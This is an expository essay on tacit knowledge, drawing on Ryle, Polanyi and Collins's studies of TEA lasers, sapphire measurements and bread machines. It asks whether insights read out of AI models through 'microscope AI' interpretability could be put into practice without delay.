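# Tacit knowledge as a barrier between scientific insight and practice

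## What tacit knowledge is, and why it matters for insight taken from AI models

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, symbols or diagrams, and that perhaps nobody can. In the early 1970s, for example, a laboratory could build a new gas laser from its circuit diagram and find that it did not work. The sociologist Harry Collins recalled the reason in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Anyone working from the diagram alone stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its lead too long, whereas people who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

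The diagram is explicit knowledge, which is stated in words, symbols or diagrams so that people can store it and send it without the person who has it. Knowledge of where to put the capacitor was tacit, but only weakly, because one sentence would have conveyed it once somebody had noticed that the length of the lead mattered. Knowledge of how to stay upright on a bicycle is more strongly tacit, because most cyclists cannot say how they do it, and a correct explanation would not keep a beginner from falling off. Later writers have sorted such cases into finer kinds. A related term, know-how, means the ability to do something successfully, whether or not the person can explain it. A cook who has published all her recipes still has know-how, though part of it is now explicit.

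Sociologists, economists and researchers who study nuclear weapons have tried to find out how far tacit knowledge slows the passage from a published result to a working device or procedure. The question now also applies to AI, because some researchers hope to learn about the world by examining what a trained model has learned, and to let people act on the results. Reading an insight out of the model and understanding it may not be enough for people to use it. The laser builders had a good diagram and understood it, but they needed more than that to build a working laser.

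### Ryle on knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished the two sorts of knowledge in an address to the Aristotelian Society in London in November 1945. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) complained that philosophers concentrated on the discovery of facts and either ignored the discovery of ways of doing things or tried to reduce it to the discovery of facts. He argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the doctrine that an action counts as intelligent only because an inner act of considering propositions accompanies and guides it. On this view, a good chess move would be two acts, thinking of the right maxim and then moving the piece.

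Ryle argued against this by imagining a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all on demand. He may still play badly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, and if it does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. One could add a further truth about when to use which maxim, but the player would have to apply that truth as well, and so on without end.

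The pattern comes from a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. In Ryle's retelling, a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still can't make the inference. Adding more propositions of this kind won't help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion. Ryle also argued that considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever start.

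Once people can cook, fish or reason, somebody can extract principles from their practice, as Mrs Beeton did for Victorian cookery and Aristotle for inference. Written rules of this kind help beginners, but they do not replace the exercises and corrections by which beginners become competent. Ryle wrote, "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." He applied the same point to knowledge of facts. Someone may have memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley and yet be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way. Ryle called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge and contrasted it with "workshop-possession", which includes being able to use the fact on a new problem.

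Most philosophers accepted his view for decades, but it has had serious opponents in the last twenty years or so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the main replies. One is that people can use what they know without first contemplating it, as when somebody leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, so the regress never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further and proposed that knowing how to swim is just knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious difficulty is that someone whose instructor points at a swimmer and says "that is a way you could swim too" can correctly believe this and still be unable to swim.

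Defenders answer that the swimmer must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a phrase that critics find obscure or question-begging. In one attempt to make it precise, the mode of presentation is like a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. On this account, a person cannot have the knowledge without being able to carry out the parts of the task. So even if know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, it does not follow that one person can teach it to another by stating the fact.

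### Polanyi on what people know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, was a physical chemist before he was a philosopher, and he took many of his examples from laboratories and hospitals. His main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), has a chapter on skills and a part titled "The Tacit Component". His best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", is in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

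Polanyi was arguing against a view of science that Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, calls objectivism. Its ideal is knowledge that is impersonal, exact and wholly explicit, with no contribution from the knower's beliefs or judgment. Positivism, which took the natural sciences as the model for all true knowledge, was one form of it. Polanyi thought the ideal was harmful, and also impossible, because explicit rules work only when somebody applies them, and applying them takes skills that the rules do not state. He counted even Ryle among his opponents. In *Commitment to Science*, a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) said that philosophers from Plato through Descartes to Ryle had agreed that whoever states a fact should know exactly what they mean and be able to give their grounds, which he believed nobody can do.

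Polanyi (1962), *Tacit Knowing*, explains how tacit knowledge works by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. "Focal" awareness is attention to a thing itself, and "subsidiary" awareness is reliance on a thing while attending to something else. A cyclist relies on a pattern of small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. Someone exploring a cavity with a probe feels the tip touch the wall by relying on the pressure against their palm and fingers. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot tell which particulars they are relying on. Attending to the particulars can also spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

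On this account, recognition has the same structure as bodily skill. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi called the lists useless until the students have learned to apply them at the bedside. He also gave the example of recognising faces. The British police of the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but used the composite only as one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of his suspected accomplice Gold, but recognised Gold when he saw a film of him walking about.

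Polanyi did not treat tacit knowledge as a fixed quantity. He allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, that this may help in training, and that to this extent explicit inference replaces tacit knowing. Turning know-how into explicit instructions that others can follow is now called codification. Polanyi thought it was always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of coordinating them. He saw the same limit in teaching. When a teacher explains a word by pointing at an instance, the pupil has to work out what the instance is meant to show, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. This is why apprenticeship is important in his work. Gulick quotes a passage from *Personal Knowledge* on the apprentice who, by watching and imitating the master, picks up rules of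 the art that the master does not explicitly know.

Ryle and Polanyi disagree about what explains skilled performance. Ryle thought it was evasive to credit a good chess player with "implicit" knowledge of maxims the player has never formulated, whereas Polanyi thought skilled people are aware of particulars that they cannot name. They agree on the point that matters for technology, which is that people can extract principles from a practice, sometimes very useful ones, but someone who has only the principles cannot yet carry out the practice.

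### Microscope AI

Interpretability research examines the internal workings of a trained AI model to explain what the model has learned. Much of it aims to check the model, for instance to catch a fault before the model is used. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI, argued that the same work also teaches people about the data the model learned from. He compared it to looking through a telescope, where a person learns something about the telescope but, more remarkably, learns about the stars.

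The proposal called microscope AI grew out of this thought. Evan Hubinger (2020) described it in two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. First, developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model is only predicting and is not optimizing, or searching for the best way to reach some objective. Then they use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and people use that understanding to inform their decisions. The model itself never acts. Hubinger presented this as a way to avoid some of the dangers of building agents, which are AI systems that take actions in the world.

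Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), had described the idea the year before in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post based on long exchanges with Olah. He used Google Translate as an example. Ordinary users get translations from the system, whereas a microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge it has implicitly acquired. In a reply to the post, Olah credited Nick Cammarata with coining the term and said that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

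Olah expected the reading to be difficult. In evhub's account, he compared it to running a compiler backwards, from the trained network to code that people can understand, possibly as much code as the whole Linux kernel. He also guessed that models beyond roughly human level would use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. Asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he said he could only speculate, but he hoped people could understand its abstractions. He expected the abstractions of more advanced systems to take more and more effort to internalise, but to be extremely useful to anyone who could.

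Hubinger calls microscope AI's ability to compete with agents "perhaps the biggest question mark" over the proposal. He asks whether improving human understanding, without building any AI system that acts, would be enough for the economic tasks people would otherwise give to agents. He thinks this very unlikely for fine motor control. It also would not help with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. He is more optimistic about work that depends on a few high-quality decisions, such as running a company or directing AI research, because keeping a human in the loop costs little there and improving that person's knowledge might be enough. People might also use the knowledge to build other, safe systems for the remaining tasks. Olah was more pessimistic. According to Hubinger, he generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and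 was mostly betting on other benefits of interpretability.

Besides the doubt about which jobs human understanding can do, there is a further doubt about how soon it can do them. In Hubinger's favourable case, a person learns more and then decides better, and for some decisions that may be enough. But a director who correctly decides to build a certain laser still needs somebody who can make it work.

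### The argument from tacit knowledge to delay

The worry that tacit knowledge would hold up the use of such insights can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Acting on an insight takes know-how that its statement does not contain.
2. Some of that know-how comes only from practice or from people who already have it.
3. For an insight read out of a model, no such people exist yet.
4. Acquiring the know-how takes time that faster understanding does not remove.

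Conclusion: delay remains after the insight is understood.

Here "understood" has to be meant in a thin sense, close to museum-possession, in which people can state the insight correctly, explain it, and tell it apart from false rivals. Polanyi counted skilled performance as a form of understanding, and Ryle would not have said that people effectively possess a fact until they can use it. In their sense, the conclusion would be close to a contradiction, because people who still cannot act have not understood.

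If acting on an insight takes know-how that people lack, and acquiring it takes time, there will be some delay. If the know-how must be learned through practice, a better manual won't remove the delay, and if nobody has the know-how yet, there is nobody to visit and learn from. People then have to reinvent it by trial and error. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone, but he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent it without even reading the literature. These premises don't determine the length of the delay, which could be an afternoon or twenty years.

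Each premise could turn out to be false, and different evidence would count against each. Evidence against the first would be a series of cases in which competent people who had only the written statement got the thing to work about as quickly as people who also had help. A theory that know-how is really factual knowledge would not be enough to refute it, for the reason shown by the swimming example.

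The second would fail if novices with only written instructions, however long, and no contact with a practitioner became as competent as people trained at a source laboratory, without needing a comparable period of practice. A source laboratory is the group that already has the technique working. Polanyi's remarks on motion studies allow for progress toward this result, and experiments would have to show how much is possible.

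An insight from a model has no practitioners. This would matter little if people in neighbouring trades could apply their skills to it, or if the model could show people how to use what it has learned. The game of go offers a hint that a model can do the latter. In a comment on evhub's post about a year after it appeared, Daniel Filan noted that players had changed their views of corner play by seeing which variations strong programs choose, and that the programs' estimates of who was winning had made games easier to review. He knew of no new go knowledge that had come from looking at the programs' internals. The players learned from the programs much as an apprentice learns from a master, by watching them play.

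Finally, the premise about time would be doubtful if the interval between understanding and working use shrank in proportion to the time that understanding takes. This could happen if better explanations spared people most of the failed attempts. Long delays in the past do not rule this out, since they usually had several causes. Western groups took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributed "at least some" of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

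## The kinds of tacit knowledge, and what is merely unsaid

The word "tacit" covers both know-how that a scientific paper omits but a short email could explain, and know-how that no document could convey. The first kind may delay other laboratories only until somebody asks the right question. When the know-how can't be written down, every newcomer needs some kind of training, and the tenth laboratory to learn a technique may take about as long as the second.

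### What a visitor picks up

In a 2001 paper, Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories during visits. He drew on the case of a Glasgow group that learned a delicate measurement on sapphire crystals from a group in Moscow.

Concealed knowledge is what the source laboratory withholds, or leaves out because the journal has too little space. For example, a laboratory might save hours by making its trial runs in a poor vacuum, then describe only the final run. Collins found this kind philosophically uninteresting, since the only obstacles to sharing it are logistics and reluctance.

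A difficult new experiment has many variables that might matter, and mismatched salience arises when two groups attend to different ones. The experienced group doesn't realise that the newcomers need telling, and the newcomers don't know what to ask. The Moscow group's own book had a drawing of a crystal hanging from a very short thread. The short thread helped the experiment, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Despite the drawing, the Glasgow group learned to keep the thread short only by watching a Russian set up the experiment.

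Conveying ostensive knowledge requires pointing, demonstrating or touching. Readers of the same book could learn that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, but no vocabulary exists for the right amount of fat. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band of grease a thread left behind.

With unrecognised knowledge, the expert does not know that there is anything to pass on, so asking the expert does not help. Early builders of the gas laser copied the short lead of working models without knowing that its length mattered. An earlier version of Collins's paper gave the example of Stradivarius, who taught his apprentices to use a varnish whose importance people had "only just" recognised about three centuries later.

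*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's later work, objects that such cases may not be knowledge at all, because nobody knew anything about the lead. The successful leads were short because people copied them, and nobody was responding to their length. This seems right about the word "knowledge", but the delay is the same whether or not we call it knowledge. The objection also suggests that a newcomer might get this kind of help from the apparatus, without meeting its builder.

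Collins's last kind is "uncognized" or "uncognizable" knowledge, such as the ability to speak grammatical sentences in one's native language. People acquire it through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Some philosophers expect a future science of the brain to explain it, while others think it is irreducibly social, and Collins left the question open. He found no sign that any of this knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. That is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to use an insight within an established field, where people will usually have this background already.

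The kinds overlap. Collins classed the greasing of the thread as mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. He also described four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. First, people meet, and what was obvious to one group becomes obvious to the other. Second, science advances, and people discover what they had been doing right. Third, the skill spreads through the community while remaining tacit. Fourth, somebody packages the procedure in a ready-to-use device. Only the second clearly produces instructions that work without personal contact, so a field can overcome its delays without codifying much of its know-how.

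### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. The obstacle may lie in people's dealings with one another, in the human body, or in the nature of society. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, he admitted that all his earlier writings had conflated the three. They are easy to confuse because they usually occur together and feel alike to learners, who in each case have to spend time with somebody who knows.

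Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It includes secrets and mismatched salience, and Collins came to think that it made up a lot of what the laser builders had lacked. People can write it down, "at least a bit at a time", if those who have it are willing and somebody notices what the others are missing. They can't write it all down at once, because even an expert who can answer any particular question can't list in advance everything that every reader might need. Much ostensive and unrecognised knowledge seems to belong here too, since a better measuring instrument or a better theory would let people write it down.

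*Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of the book, calls the relational kind an "interloper". If one person knows something and doesn't tell another, the first has explicit knowledge, the second has none, and neither has tacit knowledge. Taber is right about secrets, but less clearly right about mismatched salience, since an expert may never have formulated the point until a visitor got it wrong. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) concentrates on the relational kind for the similar reason that it exposes ambiguities in the line between tacit and explicit knowledge.

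Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body and brain. Taber notes that people can walk without being able to describe the sequence of muscle contractions involved. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society, imagined a patient whose rash depends on slight changes in her skin temperature and in the antibodies in her blood. She can't say exactly how the rash has changed because she senses these changes poorly or not at all. A machine that tracked both might lead to an equation that predicts the rash. So people can in principle write down somatic knowledge once they have a scientific explanation of it or a machine that does the job, although a human learner may not be able to use what they write.

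Collective tacit knowledge depends on judgments that people learn by living in a society. Henry's example is a flow chart for diagnosing rashes. The chart is explicit, but it works only if the patient thinks the rash is bad enough to see a doctor, a judgment that varies between cultures, and if the doctor can tell rashes from bruises and burns. Collins held that nobody can write such knowledge down "as far as we can foresee". He allowed that some genius might one day explain social life scientifically, but until then the only way he saw to learn it was immersion among people who have it.

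This is the most disputed part of the scheme. Taber suggested that if people can detect the cues that make an action appropriate, someone could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that Collins inherited a mistake from neo-Kantian philosophy, which inferred factual claims about what groups share from what is logically necessary for understanding. On that view, a social account of how people come to understand one another can explain the same things without assuming a collective stock of knowledge.

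Language models have since complicated the argument. According to Charles Lowney, Collins's other reviewer at the Polanyi Society, Collins would credit a machine with tacit knowledge if it could respond fluently to language in a way that went beyond look-up tables and mechanical rules. Current models are certainly fluent. Collins could still deny that they know anything, because he regarded even neural networks as mechanical, but it is now hard to maintain that only members of a society can use language this fluently. But nobody wrote the rules down for the models. They acquired their fluency from an enormous number of examples, and it is stored in numbers that no person could follow as instructions. Collins may therefore have been wrong about machines but right that people can't put this knowledge into a manual.

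It is hard to say how much tacit knowledge falls under each heading. Henry and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during ordinary visits, then interviewed them while they watched the recording. Most of the comments concerned things people had simply not noticed at the time, which would count as relational knowledge. But interviews can only collect what people are able to say, so the method favours the kind of knowledge that is easiest to put into words.

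### The bicycle rider

Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v:

r ∝ v²/α

Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over, and turning towards the lean counteracts this. In a steady turn of radius r at speed v, with a small lean angle α in radians, the two effects balance when v²/r = gα, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of about three degrees, the radius is roughly 50 metres. Doubling the lean halves the radius, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

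Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and people are too slow to ride by it. A rider would have to measure the lean and the speed, work out the curve and turn the handlebars, again and again, before the bicycle fell over. Polanyi concluded that the rider's knowledge is tacit. Collins replied, in an article that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, that a robot with much faster reactions might ride by the formula, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

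He made the same point with the idea of bicycling on the Moon. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a tipping bicycle would take about two and a half times as long to fall. In even weaker gravity, a rider might have time to calculate how to stay upright. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, a page of abstracts from Collins's research group, the moral of his paper on the subject is that limits of this kind have no consequences for encoding knowledge into machines. Similarly, skilled typists slow down when they attend to the keys, but Collins thought this was a fact about typists and had nothing to do with the task.

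*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this would make a cyclist's knowledge less tacit because somebody elsewhere had built a robot, although nothing about the cyclist had changed. The paper calls this "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins has described the task of cycling rather than anyone's knowledge of it. The disagreement goes away if we separate whether anybody can state how the task works from whether a learner can use the statement. Balancing on a bicycle can be described by a formula that may save an engineer a good deal of time, but a child learning to ride can't use it.

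A writer can usefully tell the child how long learning takes. Collins and two colleagues called this a second-order measure of skill in a paper summarised on the Cardiff University page. People who know that cycling takes an afternoon and the piano several years will not give up after ten minutes. The paper's main case was a vet who could not find a ferret's uterus during an operation, repeated his search six times and then closed the wound. Although he couldn't have written down how to search, he could tell a novice to try about half a dozen times before stopping.

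Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic has to judge what drivers expect and when they will give way, and these conventions differ between countries. In Collins's terms, this knowledge is collective, and neither the formula nor the balancing robot makes it explicit.

### The bread-making machine

Collins's treatment of the bicycle suggests that engineers can sometimes get around tacit knowledge by building a machine. The best-known story of this kind is in Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). A Japanese team had built a prototype home bread maker, but its bread didn't taste good. A master baker couldn't tell the engineers what they needed to know, so one member of the team became his apprentice and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. According to Nonaka and Takeuchi, the twisting was the secret, and the team went on to produce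 a successful machine. The story illustrates their theory that tacit knowledge first passes from person to person and then becomes explicit, in a step called externalization.

Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts that the twist explains the result. The taste of bread depends on the ingredients, on how the dough matures and on the baking, and he says that kneading doesn't affect it. Elsewhere Nonaka and Takeuchi wrote that the team's problem was getting the machine to knead correctly, which is a different problem from improving the taste. If so, watching the baker may well have helped. But the team made many other changes over a long development period, and people often misjudge which change led to their success. Nonaka and Takeuchi did not report what those other changes contributed, so we can't tell from their story how much the apprenticeship helped.

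Even if the twist mattered, the baker's skill may not have gone into the machine. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested the claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing the actions involved. They used a distinction that Collins had drawn with Martin Kusch between "mimeomorphic" and "polimorphic" actions. People can carry out mimeomorphic actions in the same way every time, so a machine can copy the movements. Polimorphic actions have to be carried out differently according to the situation, and only someone who understands the situation knows which way is right. Collins and Ribeiro found that the machine mimicked the mechanical side of just a few of the baker's actions, and that the rest of its success came from other people, whose help a master baker does not need.

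They called the breadmaker a "social prosthesis", a device that works adequately because the people around it make up for what it lacks. Collins later wrote that people must still judge, among other things, how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Gourlay reaches a similar view by different reasoning. He thinks the engineers designed a new way to make bread, and he borrows a comparison with flight, which people achieved only after they stopped trying to imitate birds.

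The critics have the stronger argument, because a machine that makes decent bread is poor evidence that anyone has written down what the baker knows. But their conclusion is rather hopeful where delay is concerned, since households got fresh bread without apprenticing themselves to anyone. The engineers avoided needing much of the baker's know-how by changing the task, though this took a development period in which they had to learn things that no baker could have taught them.

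### If knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Stanley and Williamson would object to treating know-how as a separate kind of knowledge. Much of their argument in *Knowing How* (2001) rests on grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "Hannah knows where to buy a bicycle", and knowing where to buy one is knowing the fact that a certain place sells them. Linguists give a single account of all such sentences, with "where", "when", "why" and "how", and Stanley and Williamson saw no good reason to make an exception for "how". They concluded that Hannah's knowing how to ride is also knowledge of a fact. Critics answer that English may be a bad guide here, since a French speaker says that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how".

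Stanley and Williamson also deny that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. A ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt she can't perform herself, and a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. Collins takes roughly the opposite view, that the puzzle arises because philosophers start from explicit knowledge, and would disappear if they took knowing something to mean knowing how to do something.

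Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, the swimming example still shows that stating the fact may not pass on the skill. People who can learn only by practising must still practise, even if what they learn counts as a fact. If the ski instructor knows how to do the stunt but can't do it, then knowing how, in Stanley and Williamson's sense, isn't enough for action. A laboratory needs the ability itself, and the theory does not offer a quicker way to acquire it.

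There is some experimental evidence that a person can discuss a subject expertly without being able to practise it. The Cardiff University group ran imitation games, in which people try to pass in conversation as members of a group to which they do not belong. Colour-blind people, who had heard talk about colour all their lives, were indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who had it. Collins, a sociologist, passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. He had learned the subject through long conversation with physicists, so good understanding may also depend on contact with people in the field.

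### Secrecy, equipment, training and complexity

When a group fails to reproduce a published result, missing tacit knowledge is only one possible reason. Collins set aside cases in which scientists lack the right equipment or specimens, or are clumsy. Distinguishing the causes matters because they need different remedies, and an AI model that explained its insights perfectly would help with only some of them.

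A secret is something its owner could write down today. If a willing laboratory with unlimited space could write instructions that let newcomers succeed, then secrecy or lack of space was what had held them back. Collins includes concealed knowledge in his list because a visit reveals it, but once someone has put a trick into words, it is explicit knowledge, however few people have access to it.

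Even an expert would fail without the right equipment or materials. To find out whether newcomers lack these or lack tacit knowledge, the expert can try the procedure with the newcomers' equipment, or the newcomers can use the expert's. Without such a swap, the two explanations are hard to separate, and for years Western groups could not rule out that the Russians had better sapphire.

Readers may be unable to use a paper because they lack prior training. A paper that gives a trained crystallographer everything they need may be useless to a chemist. If an outsider with the right general training succeeds from the text alone, the text was not missing anything. Management researchers call a group's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, which depends largely on what the group already knows. A group can add the missing training through ordinary education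 or hiring, before the insight arrives and without the source laboratory's help.

People can fail at a complex procedure even when every step is explicit and easy. If a procedure has 200 steps and a careful worker gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds only about 13 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). The worker may need to make fewer mistakes rather than learn a new skill, and checklists, tests along the way and automation all help. Economists would add that know-how sometimes stays unwritten merely because writing it down doesn't seem worth the expense.

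A visit to the source laboratory can supply nearly any of these things, whether a secret, a better specimen, general training, a checklist or tacit knowledge. If a group succeeds only after a visit, then the published account was not enough for that group, but its success doesn't show which of these it had lacked.

| Kind of obstacle | Example | Can anyone write it down? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
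| Mismatched salience (relational) | A short thread in a drawing that readers take as schematic | Yes, once somebody notices that it matters | Watching each other work, or the right question |
| Ostensive knowledge | The right amount of grease on a thread | Only roughly, until somebody finds a way to measure it | A demonstration, or a suitable instrument |
| Unrecognised knowledge | The short lead in early lasers | Not until somebody discovers that it matters | Copying working apparatus, or better science |
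| Somatic | Balancing on a bicycle | Yes, but a human learner can't ride by the text | Practice, or a machine |
| Collective | Judging whether a loaf is acceptable | Not in the foreseeable future, according to Collins | Time among people who have it, or a redesigned task that needs less of it |
| Secrecy (concealed knowledge) | A trick that a laboratory withholds | Yes, at once | Disclosure |
| Missing equipment | Poor crystals | Yes, but the text is no substitute for the equipment | Buying, borrowing or making it |
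| Lack of prior training | A chemist reading a crystallographer's paper | Yes, for trained readers | General education or hiring |
| Complexity | A procedure with 200 easy steps | Yes, at length | Checklists, tests along the way or automation |

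## Know-how that passes by personal contact: lasers and sapphire crystals

Much of the evidence that scientists pick up know-how from one another in person comes from two studies by Collins, one of people building a new laser around 1970 and the other of the sapphire measurement in the 1990s. In both cases one group had published a result, and other competent physicists who read about it could not reproduce it.

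Collins began the laser study in 1971 as a master's student at the University of Essex, before he had heard of tacit knowledge. In an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he recalled that he called his dissertation "The Sociology of the CO2 Laser" and brought in Polanyi's term only after a journal referee told him that tacit knowledge was his subject. Wittgenstein and Kuhn had already led him to expect that learning to build a laser would be more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information.

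### The TEA laser

In a gas laser, an electrical discharge gives energy to a gas, which releases some of it as a beam, in this case of infrared radiation. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the pressure of the gas. But above a few thousandths of an atmosphere the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas untouched. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, announced that it was running a carbon dioxide laser at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got past about half that pressure.

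Origin used pulses too short for an arc to build up. It also sent the discharge across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable and gave the device its name, the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", or TEA, laser. The first design was the "pin-bar" laser, named after the shape of its electrodes. In the later "double discharge" laser, a preliminary discharge prepared the gas for the main pulse. Origin first made the device work early in 1968, but the laser stayed secret for two years.

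The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built a pin-bar laser before could build another in a few days, while a double discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining. A newcomer who needed many months therefore spent most of them on something other than construction.

It was also easy to tell whether the laser worked. In another interview, *Harry's Code* (Jomisko, 2013), Collins said that the beam would make a lump of concrete smoke. He tried to do the same kind of study on gravitational-wave detectors but couldn't, because the physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. Even with the laser, success was sometimes a matter of degree. One builder told him that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers "because they don't work", except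 perhaps one day in five.

### Who learned from whom

In the summer of 1971, some months before TEA lasers went on sale, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. This method could easily miss a group that had worked alone from the literature, and such a group would have been evidence against his conclusion.

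He therefore sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the body that funded research, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire found three of the seven laboratories he already knew about, the applications four, and the citation search one. None of the checks found a laboratory that was new to him. This is only partly reassuring, because an isolated group as visible as the other seven would still have had about a one in five chance (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7) of being missed by all three checks, if the checks were independent.

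Collins toured the laboratories and interviewed their members at length. He later did the same at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A journal had rejected Origin's first article because its referee did not find it particularly interesting, and a full article did not appear until June. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from articles, preprints and internal reports alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded, apart from Origin, had been in contact with one that already had a working laser.

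Collins counted twelve such links. In four, somebody moved to another laboratory for a while, for example as a visiting fellow or a student. The others consisted of visits and telephone calls. He later called this "a very clean result", according to Fetz and Collins, and told Jomisko that only people with "prolonged social contact" had succeeded. The 1974 paper describes a less tidy result, and contact that was often less prolonged. Nobody can demonstrate a technique over the telephone, so if the calls helped, some of what the builders lacked could be put into words.

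But it mattered whether the person explaining had built the laser. Two of the people Collins interviewed described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser of its own.

Even a visit to one of these laboratories often wasn't enough. People went home, built a laser that didn't work, and then visited or telephoned again. Collins thought such failures were inevitable, because the source laboratories did not understand which features of their lasers mattered. One developer of the double discharge laser had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A British group that took up the laser too late to be in Collins's sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working one. It failed, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

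### Leads, electrodes and a second laser

A little physics shows why the long lead from the capacitor kept some early lasers from working. A wire opposes changes in the current through it, and a longer wire does so more strongly. This property is its inductance, L. When a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through a lead, the current reaches its peak after a time t. If we ignore electrical resistance,

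t ≈ (π/2)√(LC)

A straight wire has an inductance of very roughly one microhenry per metre. If the capacitor is 0.02 microfarads, the current takes about 0.22 microseconds to peak with a one-metre lead and about 0.07 microseconds with a ten-centimetre lead. The longer lead makes the pulse about three times slower and its peak current about three times smaller. This matters because the device depends on discharging before an arc forms. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line, but the line's length does not represent the lead's length.

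The 1974 paper gives a similar example involving another component. A scientist at Origin looked at another laboratory's laser and saw that its success depended on the transformer's inductance, which people then thought quite insignificant. He said he saw this only because of his previous experience. Someone with less experience could have inspected the same laser, with its owners' full cooperation, without realizing that the inductance mattered.

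With the electrodes, by contrast, people worried about something that hardly mattered. One type of double discharge laser had electrodes with carefully curved surfaces, called Rogowski profiles. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curves and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But another British laboratory had complete success with shapes cut roughly using templates and a file, as did an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

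Collins estimated that collaboration could have avoided a loss of perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as all the equipment for an expensive TEA laser. He used the figure to show what British laboratories lost by not cooperating. It does not measure the loss from knowledge that nobody could write down. The missing advice, "A file will do", fits in a short sentence, but the laboratory that needed it was out of touch with the one that had it.

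Collins later published a follow-up with Harrison, a laser scientist, about a second laser that Collins helped build. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a scientist who had already built one working TEA laser wanted another like it. He had explicit instructions and a working model, but the job was still surprisingly difficult.

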